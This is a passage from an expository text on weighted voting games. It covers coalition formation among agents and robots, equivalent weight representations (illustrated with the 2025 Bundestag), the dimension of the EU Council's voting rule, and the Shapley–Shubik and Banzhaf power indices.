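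A modeler can also reduce the number of kinds by rounding the weights down. Any team that reaches the quota with the rounded weights also reaches it with the true ones, but the algorithm may miss some possible tasks. Rounding the six agents' weights down to even numbers gives 4, 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0, which total 14, and the algorithm then finds only two tasks.

### Agents who choose their own teams

So far, a planner has assigned the agents to teams. Cao and Yang ask how much the agents lose if each one instead chooses its own team to maximise its own reward. Each team shares its reward in proportion to its members' weights. They assume that no agent can complete a task alone.

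The loss can be very large. If all six agents in the example work together, the agent with 5 units receives 5/18 of a task's reward. In the best division, every agent's reward would triple, so this agent would receive 5/6. But an agent that leaves alone earns nothing, so no agent has a reason to leave first. The same is true of a thousand agents who could complete hundreds of tasks. The best division can also be stable against moves by single agents, so the result depends on where the agents start.

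Cao and Yang find that the agents complete at least half of the maximum if teams can dismiss members they do not need and leftover agents form new teams whenever they have enough resources. Allowing any group of agents to leave together does not improve this guarantee and can make the outcome worse than a planner's.

Suppose that five agents have 9 units each, five have 2 units each, and a task needs 10. A planner would form five pairs of 9+2 and complete five tasks. If each reward is split in proportion to the units contributed, each small agent would receive 2/11 of a reward. The five small agents could instead form their own team, which has exactly 10 units, and receive 1/5 each. The large agents can then form only two pairs, with one agent left over, so the total falls from five tasks to three. This loss is partly due to the proportional rule, since the large agents would gain by offering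 the small ones more to stay.

### Tasks of different sizes and values

Real tasks are rarely all the same. Chalkiadakis and colleagues therefore define a threshold task game, which has a list of task types in place of a single quota. Type j needs T_j units and is worth u_j. A team with total weight w(S) takes the most valuable task it can complete, so

v(S) = max {u_j : w(S) ≥ T_j},

or 0 if it cannot complete any. A weighted voting game with coalition structures is the special case with one type of task worth 1. Any type that needs at least as much as another and pays no more can be deleted, because no team would choose it.

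Completing the most tasks is no longer always best when there are several types of task. Suppose the six agents can also choose larger tasks that need 9 units. They can complete either two of these, with teams of 5+4 and 3+3+2+1, or three of the smaller tasks. If a small task is worth 1, the two large ones are better only when each is worth more than 1.5, the value at which both types are worth the same per unit.

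Threshold task games can also reward partial success. If a rescue team that searches half a building achieves something useful, the modeler can add a task type with half the requirement and a lower value. Less realistically, Chalkiadakis and colleagues assume that there are infinitely many tasks of each type, so one team's choice never prevents another team from making the same choice. This assumption fails in a warehouse with one large package.

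### Agents who split their resources

In a coalition structure, each agent gives all its resources to one team. Chalkiadakis and colleagues drop this restriction and let an agent divide its resources between several teams, which they call overlapping coalitions. They describe a team by listing what fraction of its own resources each agent contributes. An agent's fractions across all teams can total at most 1.

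In one example, three agents have 2 units each and every task needs 3 units. If agents cannot split their resources, a team needs two members, so only one team can succeed and the third agent is idle. If they can, the second agent gives 1 unit each to the first and third agents, forming two teams that each have the 3 units needed to complete a task.

The gain from splitting depends on how the resources are distributed. The six agents with 18 units gain nothing, because they can already complete three tasks without splitting. Four agents with 5, 5, 5 and 3 units also have 18 in total, but without splitting they can form only two winning teams. If the agent with 3 units gives one to each of the others, they complete three tasks. The possible gain has no limit. For example, a single agent with 100 units and tasks that need 1 unit each completes one task if it cannot split its resources and 100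 if it can.

Splitting also makes the best plan easier to find. With one type of task, the planner adds up all the resources, divides by the quota and rounds down. With several types, the planner must also choose the best mix of tasks for the total resources. This is a version of the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable items into a limited space. The problem is hard in general, but Chalkiadakis and colleagues note that it is easy if the numbers are small or there are at most two types of task.

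Whether an agent can split its contribution between tasks depends on the resource. An investor can put money into several companies, and a server can divide its processing time between several jobs. A robot cannot lift two crates at once, but it can lift them one after the other if the second lift isn't urgent.

### Tests and uses in robotics

In this literature, the model has come closest to real task allocation in work on covering an area. Cheng's (2011) doctoral dissertation, *Multi-Robot Coalition Formation for Distributed Area Coverage*, used weighted voting games for robots that move in formation and sometimes have to split into smaller teams or merge with another team. Cheng tested the method in simulation and on e-pucks, small wheeled robots with limited memory and computing power. Cheng and Dasgupta's algorithms search for a single "best minimal winning coalition" rather than the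 division that completes the most tasks, and the faster one takes little more time than sorting a list of the robots.

Bachrach and colleagues used the model in 2020 to study negotiation between simulated agents. Five agents with weights of about 6 learned by trial and error to form teams that met a quota of 15 and to agree on how to share the reward. In one of their examples, the weights are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so 6+9 and 7+8 could both meet the quota at once, but only one team receives the reward. The experiments therefore test how agents bargain over a single reward rather than how efficiently they divide up a set of tasks.

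Most recent work on robot teams uses other methods. Karam and colleagues list 27 studies in which robots combine their abilities on a task that none could do alone. Three of the studies use game theory and ten use machine learning. The list shows the variety of alternatives, though Karam and colleagues do not offer it as a measure of each field's size.

Many of these methods treat the work as an optimisation problem or a market, two approaches surveyed in *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (Aziz, Pal and colleagues, 2022). In one system described by Karam and colleagues, robots bid for objects that are too large or heavy for one robot and must arrive by a deadline. In *Resource Allocation with Multi-Team Collaboration Based on Hamilton’s Rule* (2025), whole teams bid for each other's robots. Hamilton's rule comes from biology, where it predicts that an animal will help a relative if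 the relative's gain, discounted by how distantly they are related, exceeds the animal's own loss. The teams compare what one would gain from a robot with what the other would lose, and consider how important each mission is. An extra robot can then gradually improve a team's coverage of an area, without having to bring it up to a threshold.

Other researchers keep the idea of coalitions but drop the weights. In *Distributed Hedonic Coalition Formation for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2021), each robot decides whether to join a task based on which other robots are already assigned to it, so two robots with the same total capacity need not be equally good partners. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (Payne and Riley, 2026) allows every coalition to have its own value. This can represent robots that work especially well or badly together, but it loses the compactness of a weighted voting game.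 With 25 agents, there are 33,554,431 possible coalitions, and a value has to be calculated for each. Payne and Riley's algorithm divides that work evenly among the agents.

Karam and colleagues describe robots that use machine learning to decide which tasks to join when each task requires a certain number of robots. This requirement amounts to a quota with every weight equal to 1. They also describe systems in which a large language model breaks a person's instruction into smaller jobs and assigns them to a robotic arm, a four-legged robot and a flying robot according to what each can do. A single scale of weights would be of little use there, because adding more flying robots can't replace the arm.

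## Which weights and quotas describe the same game

Only the winning coalitions define a game, and many different lists of weights can produce the same winning coalitions. For example, [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1] describes both the Bundestag, whose parties have up to 208 seats, and the five robots, which have a few hours of battery life.

### Equivalent lists of weights

Multiplying the quota and all the weights by the same positive number never changes the game. But two choices of quota and weights can describe the same game without being multiples of each other. *On minimum integer representations of weighted games* (Freixas and Kurz, 2011) gives the examples [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], [4; 3, 2, 1, 1] and [11; 9, 5, 5, 4]. In all three, the first player wins with any one of the others, and without the first player, the other three win only if all of them join.

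The quota can also vary without changing the game. In the Bundestag elected in 2025, the smallest winning coalition is the CDU/CSU and SPD with 328 seats. The largest losing one is the AfD, Greens, Left and SSW with 302. Any quota from 303 to 328 would therefore give the same game as 316.

Because of this slack, the size of a parliament often matters little. In July 2024, Germany's constitutional court approved a reform that cut the Bundestag from 736 members to 630, as International IDEA's *Constitutional Court approves downsizing parliament* (2024) reported. Duman and Haake (2026) found in *A Note on the Size Reduction Reform in the German Parliament* that none of the recent reforms of how parties receive seats changed the game of forming a government, so the two standard power indices also stayed the same. If every party loses the same proportion of its seats, only rounding can change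 the game, and then only if some coalition is very close to the quota. A rule that decides which parties enter parliament can matter much more, as it did when the BSW narrowly failed to reach 5%.

Weights and quotas that describe the same game can differ in how much error they tolerate. Suppose five robots have exactly 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 hours of battery life, and a job takes 5 hours of work in total. Every minimal winning team has exactly 5 hours, so it fails if one battery falls slightly short. If the robots instead had 208, 152, 120, 85 and 64 minutes and the job took 316, the same teams would win, but each would have at least 12 minutes to spare.

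A single coalition that wins under one list of weights and quotas but loses under another proves that the two lists describe different games. Proving that they describe the same game is harder. *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule* (Ley and Merkert, 2026) cites a proof in *On the Dimensionality of Voting Games* (Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues, 2008) that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

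### Minimal integer weights

To compare games, it helps to reduce each one to its smallest whole-number weights. The first step is to list the minimal winning coalitions and the maximal losing coalitions, which are losing coalitions that would win if anyone else joined. Whole-number weights describe the game exactly when

w(S) ≥ q for every minimal winning coalition S, and

w(T) ≤ q − 1 for every maximal losing coalition T.

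A computer can then search for the solution with the smallest total weight. This problem is an integer program, like the one for assigning agents to tasks, and Freixas and Kurz knew of no method that solves it quickly in every case.

The Bundestag is small enough to solve by hand. At a quota of 316 seats:

- The CDU/CSU and Greens lose, but they win if the Left joins, so the Left needs a weight of at least 1. The same argument with the two parties exchanged applies to the Greens.
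- The CDU/CSU wins with the AfD but loses with the Greens, so the AfD must weigh more than the Greens and needs at least 2. So does the SPD.
- The CDU/CSU wins with the Greens and the Left, but the AfD loses with them, so the CDU/CSU must weigh more than the AfD and needs at least 3.
- The AfD and SPD together weigh at least 4 and lose, so the quota is at least 5.

The list [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1] meets all of these limits exactly and gives the right winning coalitions, so no whole-number list is smaller. The SSW is a dummy, so it has weight 0. The same reasoning with the two-thirds quota of 420 seats gives [5; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1].

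| Party | Seats | Minimal weight, quota 316 | Minimal weight, quota 420 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 208 | 3 | 2 |
| AfD | 152 | 2 | 2 |
| SPD | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| Greens | 85 | 1 | 1 |
| The Left | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| SSW | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced quota | | 5 | 5 |

Parties with equal weights in a column are interchangeable at that quota, as the AfD and SPD are at 316.

### Homogeneous games

In both reduced lists, every minimal winning coalition has a total weight of exactly 5. A game is homogeneous if at least one of its lists has this property. The list of seat counts lacks it, because with a quota of 316 the minimal winning coalitions have between 328 and 360 seats. The game is still homogeneous because [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1] describes it.

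Some weighted voting games are not homogeneous, meaning that no choice of weights gives every minimal winning coalition the same total weight. Suppose that five robots have 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 hours available and a job takes 9. The teams 5+3+2 and 5+3+1 are both minimal winning coalitions, and they could have the same total only if the 2-hour and 1-hour robots had equal weights. But then 4+3+2 and 4+3+1 would also have the same total, which is impossible because the first team wins and the second loses.

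Freixas and Kurz report that every homogeneous game has a single smallest list, in which each player's weight is as low as it can be in any whole-number list. Other games may have one too, including the game with the five robots, but some do not. Their example is

[12; 7, 6, 6, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2] = [12; 7, 6, 6, 4, 4, 4, 2, 3].

The last two players are interchangeable, but giving both of them 2 or both of them 3 would change the game. They must reach the quota of 12 with the player of weight 7 but not with a player of weight 6, so their weights must add up to exactly 5, which is impossible for two equal whole numbers. If interchangeable players must have equal weights, the smallest list is [14; 8, 7, 7, 5, 5, 5, 3, 3], which raises the total weight from 36 to 43.

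A weighted voting game can have several smallest lists of integer weights, but only if it has at least eight players. Even if interchangeable players must have equal weights, some games with nine or more players have several such lists. Researchers who use minimal integer weights to predict how parties share a cabinet would then have to choose between them.

### Equal players with unequal weights

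*Inconsistent weighting in weighted voting games* (Béal, Deschamps and colleagues, 2021) studies lists of weights in which interchangeable players have different weights. One of its examples is a 1963 agreement between the European Community and Turkey. If a member state objected to a loan, a committee voted on it, and each country's votes roughly matched its financial contribution. France and West Germany had 33 votes each, Italy 17, Belgium and the Netherlands 8 each, and Luxembourg 1. The quota was 67.

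France and West Germany together had 66 votes, so they needed any one other country to reach the quota of 67. If only one of them was in favour, it needed all four smaller countries to reach exactly 67. Luxembourg's single vote therefore gave it as much power as Italy's 17 votes gave Italy. The minimal integer weights for the same game are [7; 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], where 7 is the quota.

Béal and colleagues prove that interchangeable players can swap weights without changing the game, so Italy and Luxembourg could have exchanged votes without affecting any decision. Such players can also each take the average of their weights. With a quota of 316, the same coalitions would win if the AfD and SPD had 136 seats each instead of 152 and 120.

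With three or four players who all have different weights, at least two are always interchangeable, whatever the quota. For example, in a group of municipalities in Normandy whose members had 7, 5 and 3 seats, two members would have been interchangeable under any quota. The largest member counts for more than the second only if it wins, either alone or with the smallest, where the second would lose. In both cases, the second loses alone, and the largest and smallest win together. The second and smallest are then interchangeable, because each loses alone and wins with the largest.

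Five players with different weights can all have different roles in the game, as in [9; 5, 4, 3, 2, 1], where no two are interchangeable. But when Béal and colleagues treated all possible lists of weights with a given total as equally likely, the probability that some players with different weights were interchangeable rose quickly towards 1 as the total grew.

### The trading test

Not every simple game can be represented by weights. To prove that a game can't, it is enough to find k winning coalitions that can trade members so that all of them lose, with each player belonging to as many coalitions after the trade as before. The trade leaves the combined weight of the coalitions unchanged. But if the quota is q, k winning coalitions must weigh at least kq together, and k losing ones must weigh less than kq, so no weights can fit. This argument was used earlier for the matched pairs of tools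 and the parliament with two chambers.

A game can fail the test even if its players have a clear ranking. *Classes of complete simple games that are all weighted* (Kurz and Tautenhahn, 2014) gives an example with two strong players and four weak ones. A team wins if it has both strong players, all four weak ones, or one strong player and at least three weak ones. This could describe robots that work less well in mixed teams. The strong robots rank higher because one can replace a weak robot in any winning team and the team still wins. The two strong robots and the four weak ones win as separate teams, but both teams lose if they trade one strong robot for two weak ones.

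The mathematicians Alan Taylor and William Zwicker proved that the test also works in the other direction, so if a game has no weights, some trade will show it. That trade may have to involve many coalitions and may use the same coalition more than once. In *Large player classes and approximately weighted voting*, Einy and Haimanko (2026) mention nine-player games that have no weights, although no trade between two coalitions shows this. The best general guarantee they cite is that a game with n players has weights if no such trade exists with up to (n + 1)n^(n/2) coalitions, which is 196,830 for nine players.

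*Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council* (Kurz and Napel, 2015) describes an alternative to checking all those trades one by one. It solves the inequalities for winning and losing coalitions, allowing fractional weights. Any solution is a list of weights. If there is no solution, the calculation produces a proof that none exists.

### Several weights for each player

Tasks that need more than one resource often fail the trading test. Suppose robots A and B can detect fires, robots C and D can carry water, and a job needs one robot of each kind. The teams A+C and B+D both win. If they trade C for B, both new teams lose, because A+B can't carry water and C+D can't detect fires.

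A vector weighted game solves this problem by giving each player several weights, one for each quota. A coalition wins only if it meets all the quotas. In the fire example, each detector has weights (1, 0), each water carrier has (0, 1), and the quotas are (1, 1). The dimension of a game is the smallest number of quotas that can describe it in this way. An ordinary weighted voting game has dimension 1, and the fire job has dimension 2.

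Every simple game has a dimension, because for each maximal losing coalition one can add a condition that a winning coalition must include at least one player from outside it. This usually takes far more conditions than necessary. In the tools example, agents 1 and 2 can do the job together, and so can agents 3 and 4. The game has four maximal losing coalitions but needs only two lists, [2; 2, 0, 1, 1] and [2; 0, 2, 1, 1]. A team meets the first quota if it contains agent 1 or both 3 and 4, and the second if it contains agent 2 or both 3 and 4. Only teams that contain one of the two pairs meet both quotas.

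To prove that a game needs at least a certain number of lists, researchers look for that many losing coalitions, no two of which can be excluded by the same list without also excluding a winning coalition. Suppose that a job needs several skills and that exactly two robots have each one. A team of all the robots except the two welders loses, and so does a team of all except the two drillers. If these teams trade a driller for a welder, both win. The trade doesn't change their combined weight, so a list that gives both losing teams less than the quota would also exclude at least one of the winning teams. The same is true of any two skills, so each skill needs its own list, and the dimension equals the number of skills.

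A rule with several conditions can still have a low dimension. In the United Nations Security Council, a proposal needs nine of the 15 votes and the support of all five permanent members. Ley and Merkert point out that, if abstentions are ignored, one list of weights with a single quota can represent this rule. Each permanent member has a weight of 10, each other member has a weight of 1, and the quota is 54. The smallest such list gives each permanent member a weight of 7 and each other member 1, with a quota of 39. The five permanent members and four others then have a total weight of 39, while four permanent members and all ten others have only 38.

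Ley and Merkert list the US federal legislative system and the procedure for amending Canada's constitution as rules of dimension 2. Hong Kong's Legislative Council has dimension 3, as did the Council of the European Union under its previous rules.

### The voting rule of the EU Council

The Council of the European Union consists of ministers from the member states. It adopts about 80% of EU legislation under a double-majority rule, according to its publication *Qualified majority*. At least 55% of the member states, now 15 of 27, must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so 24 states can pass a law whatever their population. An abstention counts as a vote against.

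The double majority has the same form as the fire job, with states and population as the two resources, and it also fails the trading test. The 2014 populations in Kurz and Napel's study give an example. The EU then had 28 members, and a law needed either 16 states with 65% of the population or any 25 states. One winning coalition consists of the states ranked second to fifteenth by population, plus Luxembourg and Malta. Another contains every state except France, Italy, Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta. If the second coalition gives Germany to the first in exchange for Luxembourg and Malta, both become losing coalitions.

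| Coalition | States | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before the trade | 16 | 76% | Wins |
| Second, before the trade | 23 | 75% | Wins |
| First, after the trade | 15 | 92% | Loses |
| Second, after the trade | 24 | 59% | Loses |

The first coalition now has too few states and the second too few people. The same trade works without the United Kingdom, which has since left the EU. Neither coalition relied on the third provision to win, so the double majority alone needs two lists.

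The third provision hardly changes which coalitions win. Kurz and Napel calculated that it added only 10 winning coalitions to the 30,340,708 that already met both conditions. Each of the ten excludes three large states that together have more than 35% of the population. But these ten coalitions make the rule much harder to express through weights.

Ley and Merkert give a small example of the difficulty. Seven states have populations of 5, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and a law needs either at least three states with a total population of 9 or any five states. Population alone would decide if the five-state option were removed, because no two states can reach 9. The option makes the game fail the trading test. The coalition 5+3+1 wins on population, and 3+1+1+1+1 wins because it has five members. If the first coalition trades its 5 for a 3 and a 1 from the second, both have four members and a population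 of 8, so both lose.

Kurz and Napel proved in 2015 that the real Council's rule has a dimension of at least 7 and at most 13,368, and challenged other researchers to find the exact number. In *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system* (2019), Chen, Cheung and Ng reduced the maximum to 24. In *Improved lower bound on the dimension of the EU council's voting rules* (2020), Kober and Weltge raised the minimum to 8 by finding a set of losing coalitions that seven lists could not exclude. In November 2026, Ley and Merkert found eight lists that describe the rule exactly, so its dimension is 8. They believe this is the highest known for a rule in use at a major political institution.

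One of their lists simply requires 16 states. The other seven give the 22 smaller states their true populations as weights but change the weights of the six largest. In one list, France's weight is zero and Germany's is slightly below its population. Ley and Merkert verified the result by checking all 8,248,125 minimal winning coalitions and all 7,179,233 maximal losing ones.

The result applies to the 28 EU members and their populations in 2014. Kurz and Napel wrote that a British exit would not affect their lower bound of 7 on the dimension, but the exact dimension for today's 27 members could differ.

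A rule with a high dimension can still be easy to state, because the definition of dimension allows conditions to be joined only by "and". If "or" is also allowed, three lists are enough for the Council's rule: one for 16 states, one for 65% of the population and one for 25 states. A researcher can compute with these three instead of the eight.

The population list itself is hard to simplify. In the minimal integer weights that describe the same game, Germany still has a weight of 4,659,052, compared with a population of 80,780,000. Kurz and Napel warn that the common practice of rounding populations to the nearest thousand changes the set of winning coalitions.

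### Rules that are almost weighted

Lists that give the wrong result for a few coalitions may be good enough for some purposes. Leaving out the Council's third provision reduces the number of lists from eight to two, and the result is wrong for only 10 of the 268,435,456 possible coalitions.

Einy and Haimanko study how closely one list of weights can describe a game that has no exact weights. They look for weights that add up to 1 and minimise the largest amount by which a losing coalition outweighs a winning one. If this minimum is negative, the game is weighted. If it is zero, the game is roughly weighted, meaning the weights classify every coalition correctly except some whose total weight equals the quota.

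They prove that the excess is at most

(log₂ d + 2) / m,

where d is the number of classes of interchangeable players and m is the size of the smallest class. For a fleet with four kinds of robots and 100 of each, the limit is (2 + 2)/100, so no losing team would outweigh a winning one by more than 4% of the fleet's total weight. If the number of classes stays fixed while all of them grow, the share of coalitions that the best list misjudges also falls towards zero, at least as fast as 1/√m.

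The proof covers only games in which two winning coalitions can never both become losing by trading members. That excludes the Council, the fire job and the robots that work less well in mixed teams. The limit is also useless if any player is the only one of its kind, as the CDU/CSU is in the Bundestag, because m is then 1 and the limit is at least 2, while no coalition can outweigh another by more than the total weight of 1. The result is therefore more useful for large fleets with a few standard models than for parliaments with a few parties.

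## Measuring each player's power

Minimal integer weights show which parties are interchangeable, but they do not measure influence. With a quota of 316 seats, the CDU/CSU has a minimal weight of 3 and the Greens have 1, yet the CDU/CSU is pivotal five or six times as often, depending on which of the two standard power indices is used, the Shapley–Shubik index or the Banzhaf index.

### Counting orderings and counting coalitions

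For the Shapley–Shubik index, imagine that the players join a coalition one at a time in random order. At some point the coalition starts to win, and the player who joins at that moment is pivotal for the ordering. A player's index is the share of all possible orderings in which it is pivotal. With n players there are n! orderings, where n! means 1 × 2 × ... × n. If the players in a set S join before player i, they can do so in |S|! orders, and the players after i can join in (n − 1 − |S|)! orders. The index is therefore

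φ_i = Σ |S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n!,

summed over every coalition S for which i is pivotal. Each ordering has exactly one pivotal player, so the indices of all players add up to 1.

The Banzhaf index ignores the order and counts coalitions. Let η_i be the number of coalitions of other players for which i is pivotal. The other players can form 2^(n−1) coalitions, including the empty one. The index has two versions:

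absolute: β′_i = η_i / 2^(n−1)

normalised: β_i = η_i / (η_1 + ... + η_n).

The absolute index is the probability that player i decides the vote if each other player tosses a fair coin to choose between yes and no. The normalised index is the number of cases in which player i decides the vote, divided by the sum of these numbers for all players.

In the game [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1], the player with weight 3 is pivotal when the other members of the coalition have a total weight of 2, 3 or 4. A player with weight 2 is pivotal when that total is 3 or 4, and a player with weight 1 only when it is 4. Each coalition with two other members accounts for 2! × 2! = 4 orderings of the five players, and each with one or three other members accounts for 6.

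| Player | Coalitions with one other | With two others | With three others | Banzhaf count | Orderings out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (3) | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 12 + 24 + 12 = 48 |
| AfD (2) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 6 + 16 + 6 = 28 |
| SPD (2) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 6 + 16 + 6 = 28 |
| Greens (1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| The Left (1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Molinero, Monsó and Samaniego (2026), in *Principal Component Analysis and Power Indices*, give an index that offers a quick check of the Banzhaf counts. A player's index is the number of winning coalitions that contain the player, minus half the number of all winning coalitions. The CDU/CSU belongs to 13 of the 16 winning coalitions, so its index is 13 − 8 = 5, half its Banzhaf count. The index, which they present as new, is always half the Banzhaf count. Any coalition that wins without a player also wins with it, so the winning coalitions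 with the player outnumber those without it by the number of pivotal cases.

### The Bundestag at two quotas

With the two-thirds quota of 420 seats, the game becomes [5; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1]. Each player with weight 2 is pivotal in 7 coalitions and 36 orderings, and each player with weight 1 in 3 coalitions and 16 orderings.

| Party | Share of seats | Shapley–Shubik, 316 | Normalised Banzhaf, 316 | Shapley–Shubik, 420 | Normalised Banzhaf, 420 |
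|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 33.0% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 30.0% | 30.4% |
| AfD | 24.1% | 23.3% | 23.1% | 30.0% | 30.4% |
| SPD | 19.0% | 23.3% | 23.1% | 13.3% | 13.0% |
| Greens | 13.5% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 13.3% | 13.0% |
| The Left | 10.2% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 13.3% | 13.0% |
| SSW | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a quota of 316 seats, the Greens' share of power is about half their share of seats, while the CDU/CSU and SPD each have a larger share of power than of seats. Raising the quota to 420 doubles the Left's Shapley–Shubik index and cuts the SPD's by more than 40%, although neither party gains or loses a seat.

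Raising the quota from 316 to 420 makes it harder to pass anything, which the normalised figures cannot show. Without the SSW, 16 of the 32 possible coalitions win at a quota of 316, but only 9 win at 420. The CDU/CSU's absolute Banzhaf index falls from 10/16 (63%) to 7/16 (44%).

In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman distinguished the power to block from the power to initiate. A party's power to block is the share of winning coalitions that would lose without it. Its power to initiate is the share of losing coalitions that would win if it joined. Raising the quota from 316 to 420 increases the CDU/CSU's power to block from 63% (10/16) to 78% (7/9), but cuts its power to initiate from 63% (10/16) to 30% (7/23). The SPD loses both kinds of power.

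Comparing normalised indices between games can be misleading. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] and [3; 1, 1, 1, 1]. Giving the fourth player a vote reduces the first player's normalised Banzhaf index from 1/3 to 1/4, but raises its absolute index from 1/4 to 3/8. The first player is decisive more often because it no longer needs both of the other original voters, but it has a smaller share of a larger total.

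### A share of a prize or a chance of changing a vote

The two indices grew out of different ideas of power. In *A Priori Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2003) distinguish P-power, a player's share of a prize, from I-power, a player's influence over a decision. The Shapley–Shubik index estimates the share of a fixed prize a player can expect if the winners divide it among themselves. The absolute Banzhaf index estimates how often a player's vote will determine whether a proposal passes.

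For three equal voters, the Shapley–Shubik index is 1/3 each under both majority rule and unanimity. This makes sense if power means an expected share of a prize, since equal players can expect equal shares under either rule. The absolute Banzhaf index instead measures how often a voter can change the outcome, which is 1/2 of the time under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity.

Parties divide ministries among themselves like a prize, so the Shapley–Shubik index suits bargaining over a cabinet better. It gives each party's expected share before anyone knows which coalition will form. The CDU/CSU and SPD together have an expected share of 63%, but once they had formed a government they could divide the whole cabinet between them. Felsenthal and Machover add that this kind of power depends on binding agreements, which nobody can enforce in a secret ballot like the one for chancellor.

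The absolute Banzhaf index suits an ordinary bill better, because a law affects winners and losers alike and the parties care whether it passes. Coleman's two measures add useful detail when a party mainly wants to block changes or mainly wants to make them.

The team can divide the reward for a task, so the Shapley–Shubik index is the natural choice, and it can also serve as a rule for paying the agents. But an engineer may care more about how often the job depends on a particular robot. The absolute Banzhaf index measures this only if each of the other robots works half of the time. Suppose that the robots in [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1] each work 90% of the time, independently. The job then depends on the 3-hour robot 20% of the time, on a given 2-hour robot 11% of the time, and on a given 1-hour robot less than 2% of the time. The 3-hour robot is critical about 12 times as often as a 1-hour robot,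 compared with 5 times as often under the Banzhaf index.

Other indices consider only minimal winning coalitions. John Deegan and Edward Packel assumed in 1978 that every such coalition is equally likely and that its members share the prize equally. With a quota of 316, their index gives the CDU/CSU 27%, the AfD and SPD 23% each, and the Greens and the Left 13% each. Manfred Holler's 1982 index counts the minimal winning coalitions each player belongs to. The CDU/CSU, AfD and SPD each belong to three, so they score the same. Felsenthal and Machover reject both indices, partly because nobody has given a convincing reason why all minimal winning coalitions should be equally likely.

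### When the two indices disagree

The two indices differ by less than two percentage points for every party in the Bundestag. They can differ much more when a few large players face many small ones, according to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors.

Suppose that a company has 1,000 shares, of which one investor owns 400 and 600 people own one each, and that a decision needs 501 votes. In a random ordering of the shareholders, the large investor is equally likely to be in any of the 601 places and is pivotal when between 101 and 500 others come first. Its Shapley–Shubik index is therefore 400/601, or 67%. For the Banzhaf index, each small shareholder votes yes with probability 1/2, so about 300 of them vote yes. The number is almost always between 101 and 500, so the large investor almost always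 decides the vote and has a Banzhaf index of nearly 100%.

The difference comes from an assumption about how voters' choices are related. As Felsenthal and Machover mention, Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that the Shapley–Shubik index can also measure influence over a decision. In Straffin's model, each voter independently votes yes with the same probability, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Some proposals therefore get a yes from almost everyone and others from almost no one. The large investor decides the vote when this probability is between about one-sixth and five-sixths, which happens two-thirds of the time.

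Felsenthal and Machover object that the voters in Straffin's model behave like clones, which assumes more than the voting rules imply. But the Banzhaf index also needs a strong assumption here, since the 600 small shareholders cancel each other out only if they vote independently. Felsenthal and Machover cite a study of companies in which Dennis Leech found that the Banzhaf index agreed much better than the Shapley–Shubik index with expert judgments of the power of very large shareholders. For that reason, the IMF study advises against using the Shapley–Shubik index for voting bodies of this kind. The finding matters little for a parliament with five or six parties, where the two indices are usually close.

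### The axioms

Another way to choose an index is to list the properties it should have. Shapley's value for cooperative games, from which the Shapley–Shubik index comes, satisfies four:

- *Efficiency*: the players' values add up to the whole prize.
- *Symmetry*: interchangeable players have equal values.
- *Dummy*: a player who is never pivotal gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if two games are combined by adding their payoffs, each player's value is the sum of its values in the separate games.

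In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), Shapley and Shubik claimed that any way of assigning power other than theirs would lead to a contradiction, explaining in a note that it would violate either symmetry or additivity. Felsenthal and Machover point out that the proof does not work for voting. The proof covers all cooperative games, but the sum of two simple games is usually not a simple game, because a coalition that wins in both has a value of 2 in the sum.

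Pradeep Dubey repaired the proof in 1975 by replacing additivity with another condition, now often called transfer. Any two voting rules can be combined into two new ones, one that passes a proposal if either old rule would and one that passes it only if both would. Transfer requires a player's total power under the two new rules to equal its total under the two old ones. For example, if A alone decides under one rule and B alone decides under another, A's power is 1 under the first and 0 under the second. A's power is 1/2 under both "A or B" and "A and B", so the total is still 1. Felsenthal and Machover see no compelling reason why a measure of voting power should meet this condition.

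Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026) note in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* that the absolute Banzhaf index has all of Shapley's properties except efficiency, which requires the players' values to add up to 1. Efficiency is essential for dividing a prize, but the players' chances of deciding a vote need not add up to 1. The normalised Banzhaf index restores efficiency but loses the transfer property. Only the Shapley–Shubik index meets all four of Dubey's conditions, so the normalised index must fail at least one, and it clearly meets the three other than transfer.

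Adding a veto player also affects the indices differently. Suppose the Bundesrat is a single player that must consent to any constitutional amendment. In the Bundestag, the CDU/CSU is pivotal for 7 coalitions and the SPD for 3, and these counts don't change when the Bundesrat is added to each coalition. The ratio of their Shapley–Shubik indices, however, falls slightly, from 2.25 to 2.2. Molinero and colleagues list preserving such ratios as a desirable property of an index, and their version of the Banzhaf index does preserve them.

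### The objection that the indices ignore preferences

Neither index accounts for the players' preferences. At a quota of 316, both give the AfD as much power as the SPD, although no other party will work with the AfD. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected on these grounds to using power indices for the European Union. Axel Moberg, who wrote from practical experience, added that the Council usually negotiates until it reaches a consensus, so the formal vote may have little effect on the outcome.

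Felsenthal and Machover reply that the indices measure only the power that comes from the rules. They compare this power to equality before the law, which does not make people equally successful. Someone designing a voting system meant to last decades cannot know future members' preferences, and should arguably ignore those of present members. The indices also provide a baseline for measuring how much alliances and preferences change the distribution of power. They also argue that members negotiate with the voting rule in mind, and treat each round as an informal vote.

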